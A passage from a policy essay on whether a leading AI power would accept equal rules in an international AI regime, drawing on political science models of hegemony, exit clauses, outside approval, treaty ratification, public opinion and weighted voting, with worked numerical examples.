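The trade model's result is discouraging for weaker states: a merely dominant leader never creates rules, however little they cost. It may keep inherited rules, but only if it expects to need their protection later. In a simplified version of the example, today's choice of regime lasts for good, no hegemon ever appears, and future gains count as much as present ones. Under a power-based regime, the leader gets 1.1 whenever it leads and 0.8 whenever it doesn't. If it expects to lead half the time, it averages 0.95, so it does better by keeping the rules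 and getting 1. If it expects to lead more than two-thirds of the time, it does better by scrapping them.

In the full model, Carvalho and colleagues raised a dominant country's chance of keeping its lead from one period to the next, starting at 10 percent. At 99 percent, lasting rules were practically impossible. A government that expects a permanent victory in AI is close to the 99 percent case. Seeing a Chinese laboratory nearly catch up, as happened in the summer of 2026, gives a government more reason to want the protection of rules.

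Rules that are very easy to rebuild don't last either, because each dominant leader drops them, knowing that the next hegemon will bring them back. If rules are very hard to build, nobody creates them in the first place. A non-binding declaration on AI safety is easy to reissue, so by this logic a leader loses little by abandoning it.

The United States looks more like a dominant leader than a hegemon in this sense, because its partners keep buying American chips and models even though no rules protect the buyers. It also has a serious rival. When the model has two leaders, both do better if both keep the rules, but each can gain in the short run by exploiting its power while the other complies. The rules can last if they would collapse as soon as either leader dropped them. If one leader can sustain them alone, the other has a reason to free-ride, and the model has no equilibrium in which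 both reliably comply. An AI treaty that lapsed when either the United States or China left might therefore be more stable than one designed to continue without one of them.

### Exit, voice and outside options

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of threats to leave in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most may leave first. But a believable threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore.

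The strength of a threat depends on what each side would get without an agreement. In a standard bargaining model, each side first receives that amount, and then the two split the gain from cooperating equally. In the illustration, the leader gets 42 and the partners get 18 if the partners hold back. Full cooperation adds 40, so the leader ends up with 62 and the partners with 38, which leaves the gap between them unchanged at 24.

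To narrow the gap, the partners have to improve their own fallback or worsen the leader's. If they raise their own to 30, the split becomes 56 to 44. Cutting the leader's fallback from 42 to 30 without lowering their own produces the same split. A threat improves their terms only if carrying it out would hurt the leader more than it hurts them. A boycott that lowers both fallbacks by 10 leaves the gap at 24 and the split unchanged.

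Even with equal votes and equal limits, the leader can gain more than its partners, because they can compensate it in other ways. Forethought's reasons for the United States to join an international project include shared costs, access to foreign researchers, and priority for advanced chips.

Political scientists have used outside options to explain why formal rights and actual influence differ. Erik Voeten applied the idea to the UN Security Council in 2001. The United States could use force without the Council's approval, so other members with a veto sometimes had reason to accept a resolution they disliked in order to keep some influence over what happened. Jonathan Slapin later modelled bargaining under the threat of exit in international organisations and federations. In such a bargain, a small member that could easily leave still has little leverage if the other members would lose little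 by its departure.

Phillip Lipscy argued in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that the World Bank adjusted faster than the International Monetary Fund to the rise of new powers such as Japan because countries had more alternatives to it. A country unhappy with the Bank can give aid itself or work through a regional development bank, whereas the Fund has had few rivals as an emergency lender. By the same reasoning, weaker states should have more leverage over access to AI than over rules against catastrophic accidents. They can turn to Chinese models or to models that anyone can download, but a safety regime without the United States would not protect them from American mistakes.

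### Exit clauses as insurance

An exit clause can make the threat to leave easier to use, because it gives treaty members a legal right to withdraw. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024) argues that weaker states obtain either exit rights or vetoes as protection against powerful members, and that one can substitute for the other.

The working-paper version of the study, by Daßler and colleagues, sets this out as a game between a "core" that controls decisions and the "weak" states that it can outvote. Once the organisation exists, the core can adopt policies that benefit it at the expense of the weak. It will go as far as it can without driving them out. Suppose membership is initially worth 50 to the core and 30 to the weak states, and leaving without a legal right would cost the weak states 20. The model then gives these results:

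| Protection for the weak states | Weak states end with | Core ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 100 |
| Free right to leave | 0 | 80 |
| Veto | 30 | 50 |

Weak states that foresee a loss of 20 won't join without protection. The core prefers to offer them a right to exit because it loses less that way than by giving them a veto. An exit clause thus protects a weaker state from becoming worse off than it would be outside, but doesn't give it an equal share of the benefits.

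To test the theory, Daßler and colleagues looked at the founding treaties of 264 international organisations created between 1944 and 2014. They recorded whether each treaty had an exit clause and whether the organisation decided by unanimity, by majority with equal votes, or by weighted voting. Exit clauses appeared in 39 of the 94 organisations with unanimity (41 percent), 70 of the 122 with majority voting (57 percent) and 37 of the 48 with weighted voting (77 percent). The theory predicts this pattern because weaker states are most exposed under weighted voting.

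The pattern held after statistical controls for the organisation's subject, the number of members and the differences in power between them, although missing data cut the sample to 171. The estimated chance of an exit clause was about 40 percent when decisions needed unanimity and almost 70 percent when they didn't. Without unanimity, it was above 90 percent where founders were most unequal in power. The working paper acknowledges that this is a correlation. Founders choose the voting rules and the exit rules together, and the data can't show that weaker states demanded the clauses.

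*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (2025), by the same three political scientists, describes the founding of the International Monetary Fund. Western powers claimed larger shares of the vote, and weaker countries feared how they would use them. An adviser to the US State Department explained that the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large voters. Developing countries gained more at the International Seabed Authority, where they feared that weighted voting would favour rich countries and got majority voting as well as an exit clause.

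The model gives a different result if a state gains by leaving while the others remain bound. If the state would gain more than it loses by leaving illegally, the core has to treat weak states well to keep them from quitting, so they will join without a veto or an exit right. China could gain this way by leaving an agreement to limit AI training and overtaking rivals that still obeyed the limit. A country with no frontier developers gains nothing this way, so it needs formal protection more.

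### When the dominant state leaves

Strong states can also use exit rights. Daßler and colleagues warn that powers in relative decline now use vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions, although founders included these rights to reassure weaker states.

*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) collects 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States withdrew from a multilateral institution or ended its commitment to one. The results varied widely. Iran stopped complying with the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States left, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, fell into a financial crisis. But the remaining members of the Paris climate agreement strengthened it.

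Heinkelmann-Wild expected an institution to survive more often if other powerful states remained in it, or if it had strong capacities and legitimacy of its own. He expected it to do worse if the United States controlled something essential to the problem, such as nuclear weapons or a large share of carbon emissions. His statistical analysis supported these expectations.

Threatening to leave or stay out would work poorly in an AI regime, because other states could replace American money and staff but could not limit American training runs. They might still cooperate without the United States on incident reporting or shared testing. Carvalho and colleagues discuss a similar option for trade, a "WTO-1" that excludes a disruptive leading power. Excluding that power removes the member most tempted to undermine the rules, but the others also lose the gains from trading with the largest economy.

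### What weaker states control in AI

The United States leads in frontier models and chip design but depends on other countries for much of what goes into them. The table lists the main dependencies.

| Input | Who controls it | Effect of a cut-off | Main weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics | Slow, because installed machines keep running | The machines contain American technology |
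| Fabrication of advanced chips | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan | Fast and severe | Taiwan relies on American help against China |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | Fast | South Korea relies on American troops, and one supplier is American |
| Research talent | Many countries, though much of it works in the United States | Gradual | Governments cannot easily call emigrants home |
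| Markets | The European Union, Japan, India and others | A quick loss of revenue | Domestic firms lose access to the best models |

Forethought lists ways other states could use these assets to bring the United States into an international AGI project. Chip-producing countries could refuse to supply American companies or threaten to supply China instead. Governments could stop their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, buy up chips for a common project, or build a rival project. The list also includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war.

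The most drastic threats are hard to take seriously from American allies, because carrying them out would mean attacking the country that protects them. A threat to supply China is also less believable than it sounds. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in 2023, after the United States used its leverage to press them to do so.

A Dutch ban on lithography exports would take a long time to work. ASML's most important customers are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban on exports to the United States would hardly affect the chips that American companies buy from Asia. To restrict those chips, the Netherlands would also have to cut off Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories could still use the machines they already have. Withholding memory would work much faster because the leading AI chips cannot run without it.

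China has shown that control of a key input can win concessions. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some of their newest export restrictions for a year. But China is a great power that does not depend on American protection, and it won only a temporary bilateral deal.

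### Could the weaker states build their own frontier AI?

A rival project would directly improve the weaker states' fallback if they left or stayed out. Abecassis and colleagues propose one for "AI bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries could build competitive models by pooling computing power, researchers and data.

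Their figures show that the group started far behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, about 7 percent of the American total. The European Union planned to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If each chip matched an H100 and each site had 100,000, the five sites together would have a little under half the computing power the United States had in 2025.

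Money is also a problem for the bridge powers. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, roughly as much as the €20 billion in EU commitments they count. They put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025. They don't expect the bridge powers to match this, but they point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with less money. They also suggest concentrating on new methods and reliability.

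The claim about talent is weaker than it first appears. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers with Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning" were born or work outside the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California therefore counts as potential talent for the project. The figure shows that many leading researchers have ties elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how many would move. Citations are also a poor guide to who can run a very large training project.

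The project would have some value even if it stayed behind the frontier. A government that could fall back on a reliable model six months or a year behind would suffer less from an American cut-off. Models that anyone can download already offer some of this protection. The blueprint estimates that they trail the best closed models by about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall. But it warns that governments may stop companies from releasing such models once they become dangerous enough.

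A third serious competitor could also make the race more dangerous. Forethought mentions that states with their own programme could threaten to cut corners on safety and go faster. The threat might frighten Washington into an agreement, but if it failed, the weaker states would face the same accident risk as everyone else.

### Are the threats credible?

Withholding supplies would cost the supplier money, and American retaliation could cost it more. The bridge powers' project would be vulnerable to such retaliation. Abecassis and colleagues write that sufficient computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", the chips used to train AI, and their plan assumes continued access to them. The United States could cut off that access before the project produced anything. It could also withhold its best models from countries that joined a boycott, or link the dispute to defence, as it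 did when it pressed South Korea to give up a French nuclear plant in the 1970s.

Suppose the partners in the earlier illustration are four supplier states, and a boycott lowers the United States' fallback from 42 to 25 and theirs from 18 to 10. The gap shrinks from 24 to 15, so the boycott improves their terms. If the United States then retaliates and lowers their fallback by another 9 without lowering its own, the gap returns to 24 and the suppliers have gained nothing. Retaliation would usually hurt the United States too, since its companies would lose sales, but it has more ways to retaliate than any single supplier.

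Side deals could also undermine the suppliers' threat. While the four suppliers hold back, they get 18 in total, or 4.5 each, compared with 12.5 each under equal rules. But a supplier that expects the others to give in may accept 6 from the leader rather than be left alone with 4.5. If all four do this, they commit fully for 24 in total and the leader keeps 76. The United States has already drawn suppliers such as Japan and South Korea into its own partnership through the Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains.

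Side deals work less well when the leader needs every supplier. An advanced AI chip requires lithography, fabrication and memory, and a shortage of one makes the others much less useful. Suppose the total gain stays at 60 until all four suppliers agree. The first three deals then add nothing, and the fourth adds 40. The last supplier can ask for far more than 6, which gives the others a reason not to settle early. Researchers, investors and customers do not have the same leverage, because the leader can replace some of them. A coalition built around a few indispensable chip suppliers would therefore be harder to split than a broad coalition of buyers, at least until the United States produces more of these inputs at home.

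Forethought admits that many of the threats it describes look unlikely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave everyone else powerless. Countries might then accept losses that now seem absurd. But the United States would also see more value in winning and would accept greater losses to resist the threats. Forethought thinks American leaders will more likely treat AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet.

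It also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because its plan requires so little of the United States. The plan gives the United States a majority of the votes and lets it make most decisions. Washington would have to give up much more to accept an equal vote and equal limits on training, so weaker states would need stronger threats to get them.

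## What can a government prove to its voters and to other states by accepting equal rules?

A leading power's government may have its own reasons to want equal terms, even when weaker states cannot force it to accept them. Most people cannot judge whether a new AI model is safe to release or a training limit is strict enough, or see whether officials wrote a rule to please a company. A government that praises its own policy convinces mainly the people who already trust it. Outsiders who check the policy can convince other people too, but only if they are independent of the government.

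### Approval from outside

Political scientists have worked out this idea mostly for wars. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush sought a UN Security Council resolution authorising force, despite a substantial risk that the Council would refuse. *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics* (Fang, 2008) explains such behaviour with a model of democratic leaders and their voters. Honest leaders in the model care about the outcome of a foreign crisis and are willing to consult an international body, while others have private agendas and would rather avoid it. If voters expect honest leaders to consult, a leader who refuses looks dishonest and may lose the next election. Fear of losing can lead even a leader with a private agenda to consult.

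How much voters learn from an approval depends on how often the body approves unjustified policies. Suppose a government wants to allow the release of a powerful AI model, and voters think there is a 40 percent chance that the release is justified. A captive body, which usually does what the government wants, approves 95 percent of justified policies and 90 percent of unjustified ones. Out of 1,000 such policies, it would approve 380 of the 400 justified ones and 540 of the 600 unjustified ones. Since 380 of the 920 approved policies are justified, an approval raises the voters' estimate only from 40 to 41 percent.

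If an independent body approves 80 percent of justified policies and 10 percent of unjustified ones, it would approve 320 of 400 justified policies and 60 of 600 unjustified ones. Because 320 of the 380 approved policies are justified, its approval raises voters' belief that a policy is justified to 84 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

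| Body | Chance of approval | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | 92% | 41% | 25% |
| Independent | 38% | 84% | 13% |

The independent body is much riskier to consult, because it turns down one in five justified policies and a refusal does a lot of damage. A government with a good case can take that risk more easily than one with a bad case, which expects approval 10 percent of the time.

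Voting rules affect how much evidence a body's approval provides that a policy is justified. In a hypothetical body with nine votes and simple majority rule, the leading power always votes for its own proposals. Each of the other votes independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a justified policy and a 30 percent chance of supporting an unjustified one. If every member has one vote, approval raises an observer's belief that the policy is justified from 40 to 76 percent. If the leading power has four of the nine votes, it needs only one more, so the body approves 83 percent of the leading power's unjustified policies and approval raises the observer's belief only to 44 percent.

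A veto weakens this signal less. It can only block decisions, so it does not help a government win approval for its own proposal. But voters learn little when the body fails to condemn a policy, since the leading power could have blocked the condemnation.

The body's staff also need to be able to tell good policies from bad ones. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models a body like the World Bank, whose staff recommend projects to a dominant state and the other members. As the staff become more expert, the other members follow their recommendations more often, so the dominant state's extra votes matter less and it would lose less by giving them up. But it gets fewer of the projects it wants for political reasons, and above a certain level of expertise it prefers to leave. The main version of the model assumes that the dominant state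 does not care whether projects help development. A government that itself wanted to prevent an AI disaster would have more reason to stay in an expert body.

Equal votes are also much weaker evidence if the leading power can buy them or punish members for how they vote. Malis and colleagues mention that Zimbabwe reversed its position in the Security Council in 1992 after it voted against an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq and was threatened with new conditions on its International Monetary Fund loans.

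### Do voters listen to outside bodies?

Voters can also learn from a government's choice of which international body to consult. *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (Chapman 2007) uses a model to conclude that leaders should prefer to consult bodies that dislike change, because their approval is more convincing. But *Information and International Institutions Revisited* (Fey, Jo and Kenkel 2012) found errors in the model's solution, including that voters did not draw the right conclusions from a leader's decision to act alone or go through the body.

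Fey and colleagues worked out two correct solutions. If voters want change, the leader always acts alone. If voters are cautious, the leader always consults the body, but voters oppose the proposal whatever the body answers. The model has many other solutions, so the correction does not make outside approval worthless. But it does weaken the theory, which holds only if voters expect the body's answer to depend on the merits of the policy. The Bayes example assumes that they do.

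Experiments suggest that outside approval influences people. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) used opinion surveys and an experiment about a hypothetical American use of force, and found that the positions of international institutions affected public support.

It is less clear that independence is what persuades them. *Social Cues* (Chu 2025) compares the Security Council, whose members have very different interests, with NATO, which has a reputation for siding with the United States. If people wanted an independent judgement, the Council should have had more influence. In experiments on humanitarian wars, NATO's approval raised American support whether or not the Council had approved, while the Council's approval added little once NATO had approved. Japanese respondents reacted much as Americans did. British members of parliament preferred an intervention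 with only NATO's approval to one with only the Council's. Egyptians cared little about either, and the Arab League influenced them more.

Chu concludes that people take cues from countries they see as part of their own group. An American government might therefore get most of the domestic benefit of outside approval from a body of democratic allies, without giving China a vote. This seriously weakens the argument that voters push a leading power towards equal status with its rival. But while allies can say that an American policy is reasonable, they cannot show voters that China is keeping to the same limits, which may be what voters most want to know about an AI treaty.

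### Convincing other governments

Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states go to the Security Council before using force when they could act alone, and argues that the most important audience is abroad. Foreign leaders worry about what a powerful state will do next, and foreign publics do not know whether its policy benefits anyone else. Going through a neutral body reassures the leaders because it limits the state's options, forces it to bargain, slows it down and exposes it to scrutiny. A state with aggressive plans would be less willing to accept these constraints. The body's approval also makes it easier for foreign leaders to defend their support at home. In January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians in one survey said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

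Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. The United States supplied most of the forces and found its coalition a military burden, yet it sought Security Council resolutions at every stage, and the Council passed twelve before the fighting began. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and Japan alone contributed about $10 billion. Officials in the George H. W. Bush administration said they had wanted political advantages from the UN, which fits the theory. But many governments might have supported the war without the Council's approval, because Iraq had annexed a neighbouring state.

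The same reasoning would apply to AI. Suppose a leading power gains 25 from reassuring other states. A cautious government loses only 10 by accepting a training limit with inspections, because it would have moved slowly anyway. A government that hopes to dominate others with AI loses 40. On balance, the cautious government gains 15 by accepting and the aggressive one would lose 15, so other states can learn a lot from whether a leading power accepts. If the rules exempt the leading power, or consist of a declaration that nobody checks, either government loses almost nothing by accepting them. Both will accept, so other states learn nothing about either.

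This argument mainly supports equal constraints and equal inspection. An equal vote strengthens the signal somewhat, because the leading power can no longer loosen an inconvenient limit by itself. Inspection matters more, because an aggressive government could also sign the rules and cheat.

### Showing that a policy is not a favour to a lobby

Voters may suspect that a government is serving an industry at their expense. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002), by Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff, applies this idea to trade. A leader can please an industry by raising tariffs, which consumers pay for. When the economy does badly, voters cannot tell whether protectionism or bad luck is to blame, so they may throw out a leader who did nothing wrong. A trade agreement helps because foreign partners complain loudly when a government breaks it. If nobody complains, voters have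 some reason to blame bad luck. The theory predicts that democracies will sign more trade agreements, since their leaders have more to fear from voters, and the paper finds this pattern in postwar data.

The AI equivalent would be a serious accident. Suppose the chance of one is 3 percent if the government enforces its safety rules and 6 percent if it lets favoured companies ignore them. Voters initially consider the two equally likely. After an accident, they put the chance that the government enforced the rules at only 33 percent. Now suppose foreign inspectors would expose 80 percent of violations and never make a false accusation. If an accident happens and the inspectors have reported nothing, voters put that chance at 71 percent. Inspections therefore give an honest government some protection from undeserved blame, but only if the inspectors have access to its own companies' data centres.

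Milner made a related argument about foreign aid in a 2006 chapter, *Why Multilateralism?* Voters in donor countries rarely know whether aid reaches poor people or rewards allies and exporters. Governments can reassure them by sending money through bodies such as the World Bank, which no single donor controls. Milner found that donors used multilateral channels more when their voters were more sceptical about aid.

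Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, point out that Milner's argument is about public perception and does not establish that multilateral aid is any better. They cite research in which multilateral donors favoured corrupt governments about as much as individual donors did. Lobbies that have captured a national government will also try to capture an international body, where voters cannot punish corrupt officials at elections. Banks' campaign contributions, for example, influenced how American legislators voted on a bailout by the International Monetary Fund. The risk is probably greater in AI, because leading companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, and an inspectorate would have to hire some of them or rely on the companies' explanations.

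The trade argument also assumes that ordinary voters hear about violations and change their minds. Bearce and Cook (2015) noted that researchers had made relatively little effort to find out whether international factors influence individual attitudes. Weak agreements may also do little to change leaders' behaviour. The political scientist Justin Melnick modelled pledge-and-review, in which states choose their own targets and then have their progress reviewed. He found that leaders put no more expected effort into global public goods than they would without it.

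### Tying the hands of the next government

Even if a government proves its good intentions, its successor can drop its AI policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. An international agreement might make such reversals harder.

The best-known account of this motive is the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000). He studied which governments wanted a court with compulsory jurisdiction and a right for individuals to bring complaints when the European Convention on Human Rights was negotiated in 1949 and 1950. The strongest supporters were new democracies such as West Germany and Italy, whose governments feared that extremists might come to power and wanted an outside check on them. Britain and other long-established democracies, which should have led the way if they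 had simply wanted to spread their values, resisted binding enforcement, and so did undemocratic governments.

On this evidence, the United States is a poor candidate because it is an old democracy whose leaders have usually trusted their own institutions more than foreign ones. But its AI policy is much less settled than its democracy. A president who thought a successor might abandon safety rules under pressure from companies would have a motive like the postwar German government's.

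Agreements can also change the balance between lobbies. *International institutions mobilize* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes the usual argument. Before a country joins a trade institution, the industries that fear imports are well organised, while exporters who would gain from compliance are not. Joining gives the exporters a reason to organise. An AI treaty might also give companies that sell secure chips, testing or monitoring a reason to organise, since their business would depend on the rules. However, these companies are small compared with the developers and chipmakers that might want to escape the limits.

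The American constitution makes treaties hard to join and fairly easy to leave. Two-thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 attend. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. In 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which sets the same limit for every member, got only 48 votes. But President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

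A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can easily undo it. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way and has since left, rejoined and left again. Other governments would therefore find a ratified AI treaty more convincing than a president's signature, partly because ratification would require support from both parties.

Because leaving a treaty is so easy, a later president may comply with an AI treaty less because the law requires it than for fear that China would stop complying too. That fear is a reason to comply only if the treaty actually limits China. It also gives a government no particular reason to want equal votes. A government that wants its rules to last would rather make them hard to amend, for instance by requiring unanimity, than let a majority of other states change them.

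### American opinion and company pressure in 2026

Many Americans have worries about AI that their government could respond to. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

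Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

Voters might find these calls more believable because they come from people who earn their living from AI and have something to lose from slower development. But voters might also suspect that established companies would gain from rules that newer competitors cannot afford to follow. A government that adopted the companies' proposals would have to show that it was not doing them a favour. A government that rejected all limits would be suspected of favouring chipmakers and investors, who profit from faster development.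 Outside inspectors could help in either case, as long as the companies did not choose them.

The evidence so far does not show whether Americans want international rules. The most relevant experiment is in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

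Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large, although it was stronger for military AI. Americans clearly favoured safety but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. In the pooled results, combining a safety aim with international rules added no support beyond the separate effects of each.

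This is fairly good news for a president, because American voters do not seem to reject international AI rules on principle, and they want safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about equal votes, foreign inspectors, or whether rivals would accept the same limits. A respondent who chose "international" may have pictured a UN agency, a club of allies, or a treaty that binds China.

The case for equal limits is probably strongest against McBride and Thierer's objection that rivals would use a pause to catch up. That objection is much weaker if China accepts the same limits and inspectors can check them. Research on climate policy only partly supports this case. In a 2013 experiment by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, people in four rich countries, including the United States, were more willing to support a climate agreement when more countries took part. But Dustin Tingley and Michael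 Tomz found in 2014 that few people wanted their own country to cut fossil fuel use only if others did the same.

Voters may demand reciprocity more strongly on AI than on climate change, because a country that slows its AI work alone may be overtaken, while cutting emissions alone still reduces warming a little. An experiment could test this by asking voters about identical AI limits with and without Chinese participation.

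Voters may accept equal limits and still resent giving other states an equal vote. A politician could easily campaign on "China has to follow the same rules as we do", but would find it much harder to defend a body in which China and a dozen smaller states could outvote the United States on what American companies may build. Polls taken before such a campaign might not reveal this resentment. *At What Cost*, a study of American support for international organisations, acknowledges that public opinion about these bodies can be latent, meaning that people have views they rarely think about until politicians raise the subject. Opponents of a treaty would certainly raise it, and they could block ratification by persuading 34 senators.

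### The Chinese government's two audiences

Theories about voters apply only weakly to Chinese leaders, who do not face competitive national elections but still care about public approval and rivals within the Communist Party. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents supported AI regulation more strongly than those in any other country, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States. They also preferred national rules to international ones and strongly favoured government over company control. Respondents may be wary of criticising official policy, but the results give little reason to think that foreign approval would make Beijing's AI policy more popular at home.

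Equality itself could matter more to China's domestic audience. Chinese schools teach that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century were a national humiliation. The government would find it hard to defend foreign inspections of Chinese data centres if American ones were exempt. If Chinese inspectors had the same rights in the United States, the government could present the agreement as proof that Washington treats China as an equal. China might therefore reject an American offer of unequal terms even if it would gain materially from them.

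China has more to prove to other states than the United States does, because outsiders know less about what happens inside it. Suppose other states initially see a 50 percent chance that a country is keeping to a training limit. In an open country, journalists, courts and whistleblowers might expose 80 percent of violations, so if no violation is reported, that estimate rises to 83 percent without inspectors. In a secretive country, only 20 percent of violations might come out, so the absence of reports raises the estimate to just 56 percent. If inspectors who would catch 80 percent of the remaining violations also find nothing, the estimate rises to 96 percent for the open country and 86 percent for the secretive one.

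Inspection therefore adds 13 points for the open country and 30 for the secretive one. This gives China a good reason to accept inspectors if it wants other states to trust it. It also gives the United States a reason to accept the same inspections in return, because it would learn more about China's compliance than China would learn about US compliance. Washington has to weigh that gain against the risk of leaks from its own data centres.

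## Which voting rules and institutions can a strong state live with?

A government that accepts equal limits and foreign inspectors may still refuse to let other states set those limits by vote. It risks being outvoted on measures it opposes and failing to win enough support for measures it wants. Each voting rule balances these risks differently.

### Who can block and who can be outvoted

Suppose an AI body has seven members. One strong member has 40 percent of the voting weight, perhaps because it pays 40 percent of the budget, and the other six have 10 percent each. If each of the six votes independently and is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, they can split in 64 equally likely ways. The table shows how the strong member would fare under five rules.

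| Rule | Partners the strong member needs | Others needed to outvote it | Chance that a proposal it supports passes | Chance that a proposal it opposes passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, majority of four | 3 | 4 | 66% | 34% |
| Equal votes, unanimity | 6 | Impossible | 2% | 0% |
| Weighted votes, 51% threshold | 2 | 6 | 89% | 2% |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds threshold | 3 | Impossible | 66% | 0% |
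| Double majority (51% of the weight and four members) | 3 | 6 | 66% | 2% |

With equal votes, any four of the six other members can outvote the strong member. With weighted votes and a 51 percent threshold, the six can still outvote it with their combined 60 percent, but only if they all vote together. A two-thirds threshold gives the strong member a veto, because the other six fall short even when united. But the strong member then needs three partners to pass anything, as many as it needs under equal votes.

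The example also shows why American power in the International Monetary Fund falls as the required majority rises. At the 51 percent threshold, the strong member's vote decides the result in 56 of the 64 splits. At two-thirds, it decides only 42, while each small member's vote decides 10 instead of 6. The strong member's share of power on the Banzhaf index, which is calculated from these counts, drops from 61 to 41 percent. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* calculated this index for all 191 members of the Fund and found that power matched voting weight most closely at a threshold of 58 or 60 percent.

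A state can have a vote that never affects the outcome. In the council of the early European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision normally needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

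A unanimity rule lets a strong state block any decision it opposes, but it gives every other member the same veto. In 2011 Turkey held up NATO's planning for the Libya campaign because the alliance acts only by consensus. A leading AI power that wanted quick joint action against a dangerous training run would find such delays frustrating.

A double majority requires both enough voting weight and enough members. The Council of the European Union normally needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) recommended a similar rule for the IMF, partly because it would encourage developing countries to build coalitions without a fight over how many votes each should have. In the seven-member example, a double majority is almost as safe for the strong member as a veto. It also reassures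 the others, because the strong member can no longer get its way with just two allies.

A reserved seat guarantees a state a place on a smaller council, but it protects the state much less than a veto unless it comes with one, as permanent seats on the UN Security Council do. Some bodies instead group the seats into chambers. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, a decision with two-thirds support still fails if most members of any one chamber oppose it. If the strong member in the example shared a chamber with two others, it could block a decision with the help of either one.

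The value of a veto also depends on what happens when no decision passes. If a training limit lapses unless members renew it, a leading power with a veto can end the limit alone. If the limit stays until members vote to lift it, the leading power's veto can't end it, and a rival's veto can keep it in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this second kind of default for surprise inspections that one member requests of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so a state would need many other members' votes to block one.

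ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is a real case close to the seven-member example. The European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and the other six members, including the United States and China, have roughly 10 percent each, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). But ITER requires unanimity for the budget, new members and the choice of director-general. The United States and China therefore accepted a small share of the votes in a project where they could block the most important decisions.

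### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

Higher voting thresholds make decisions harder to reach but reduce a member's risk of being outvoted. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) analyses voting rules in terms of decision costs, which are the time and concessions needed to win enough votes, and exploitation costs, which fall on members who lose a vote and must accept the result.

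Suppose the seven members have equal votes and each independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting any given proposal. If four votes are enough, 87 percent of proposals pass, and 22 percent of all proposals pass over a given member's objection. If six votes are needed, those figures fall to 33 percent and about 4 percent. Under unanimity, no proposal passes over a member's objection, but only 8 percent pass.

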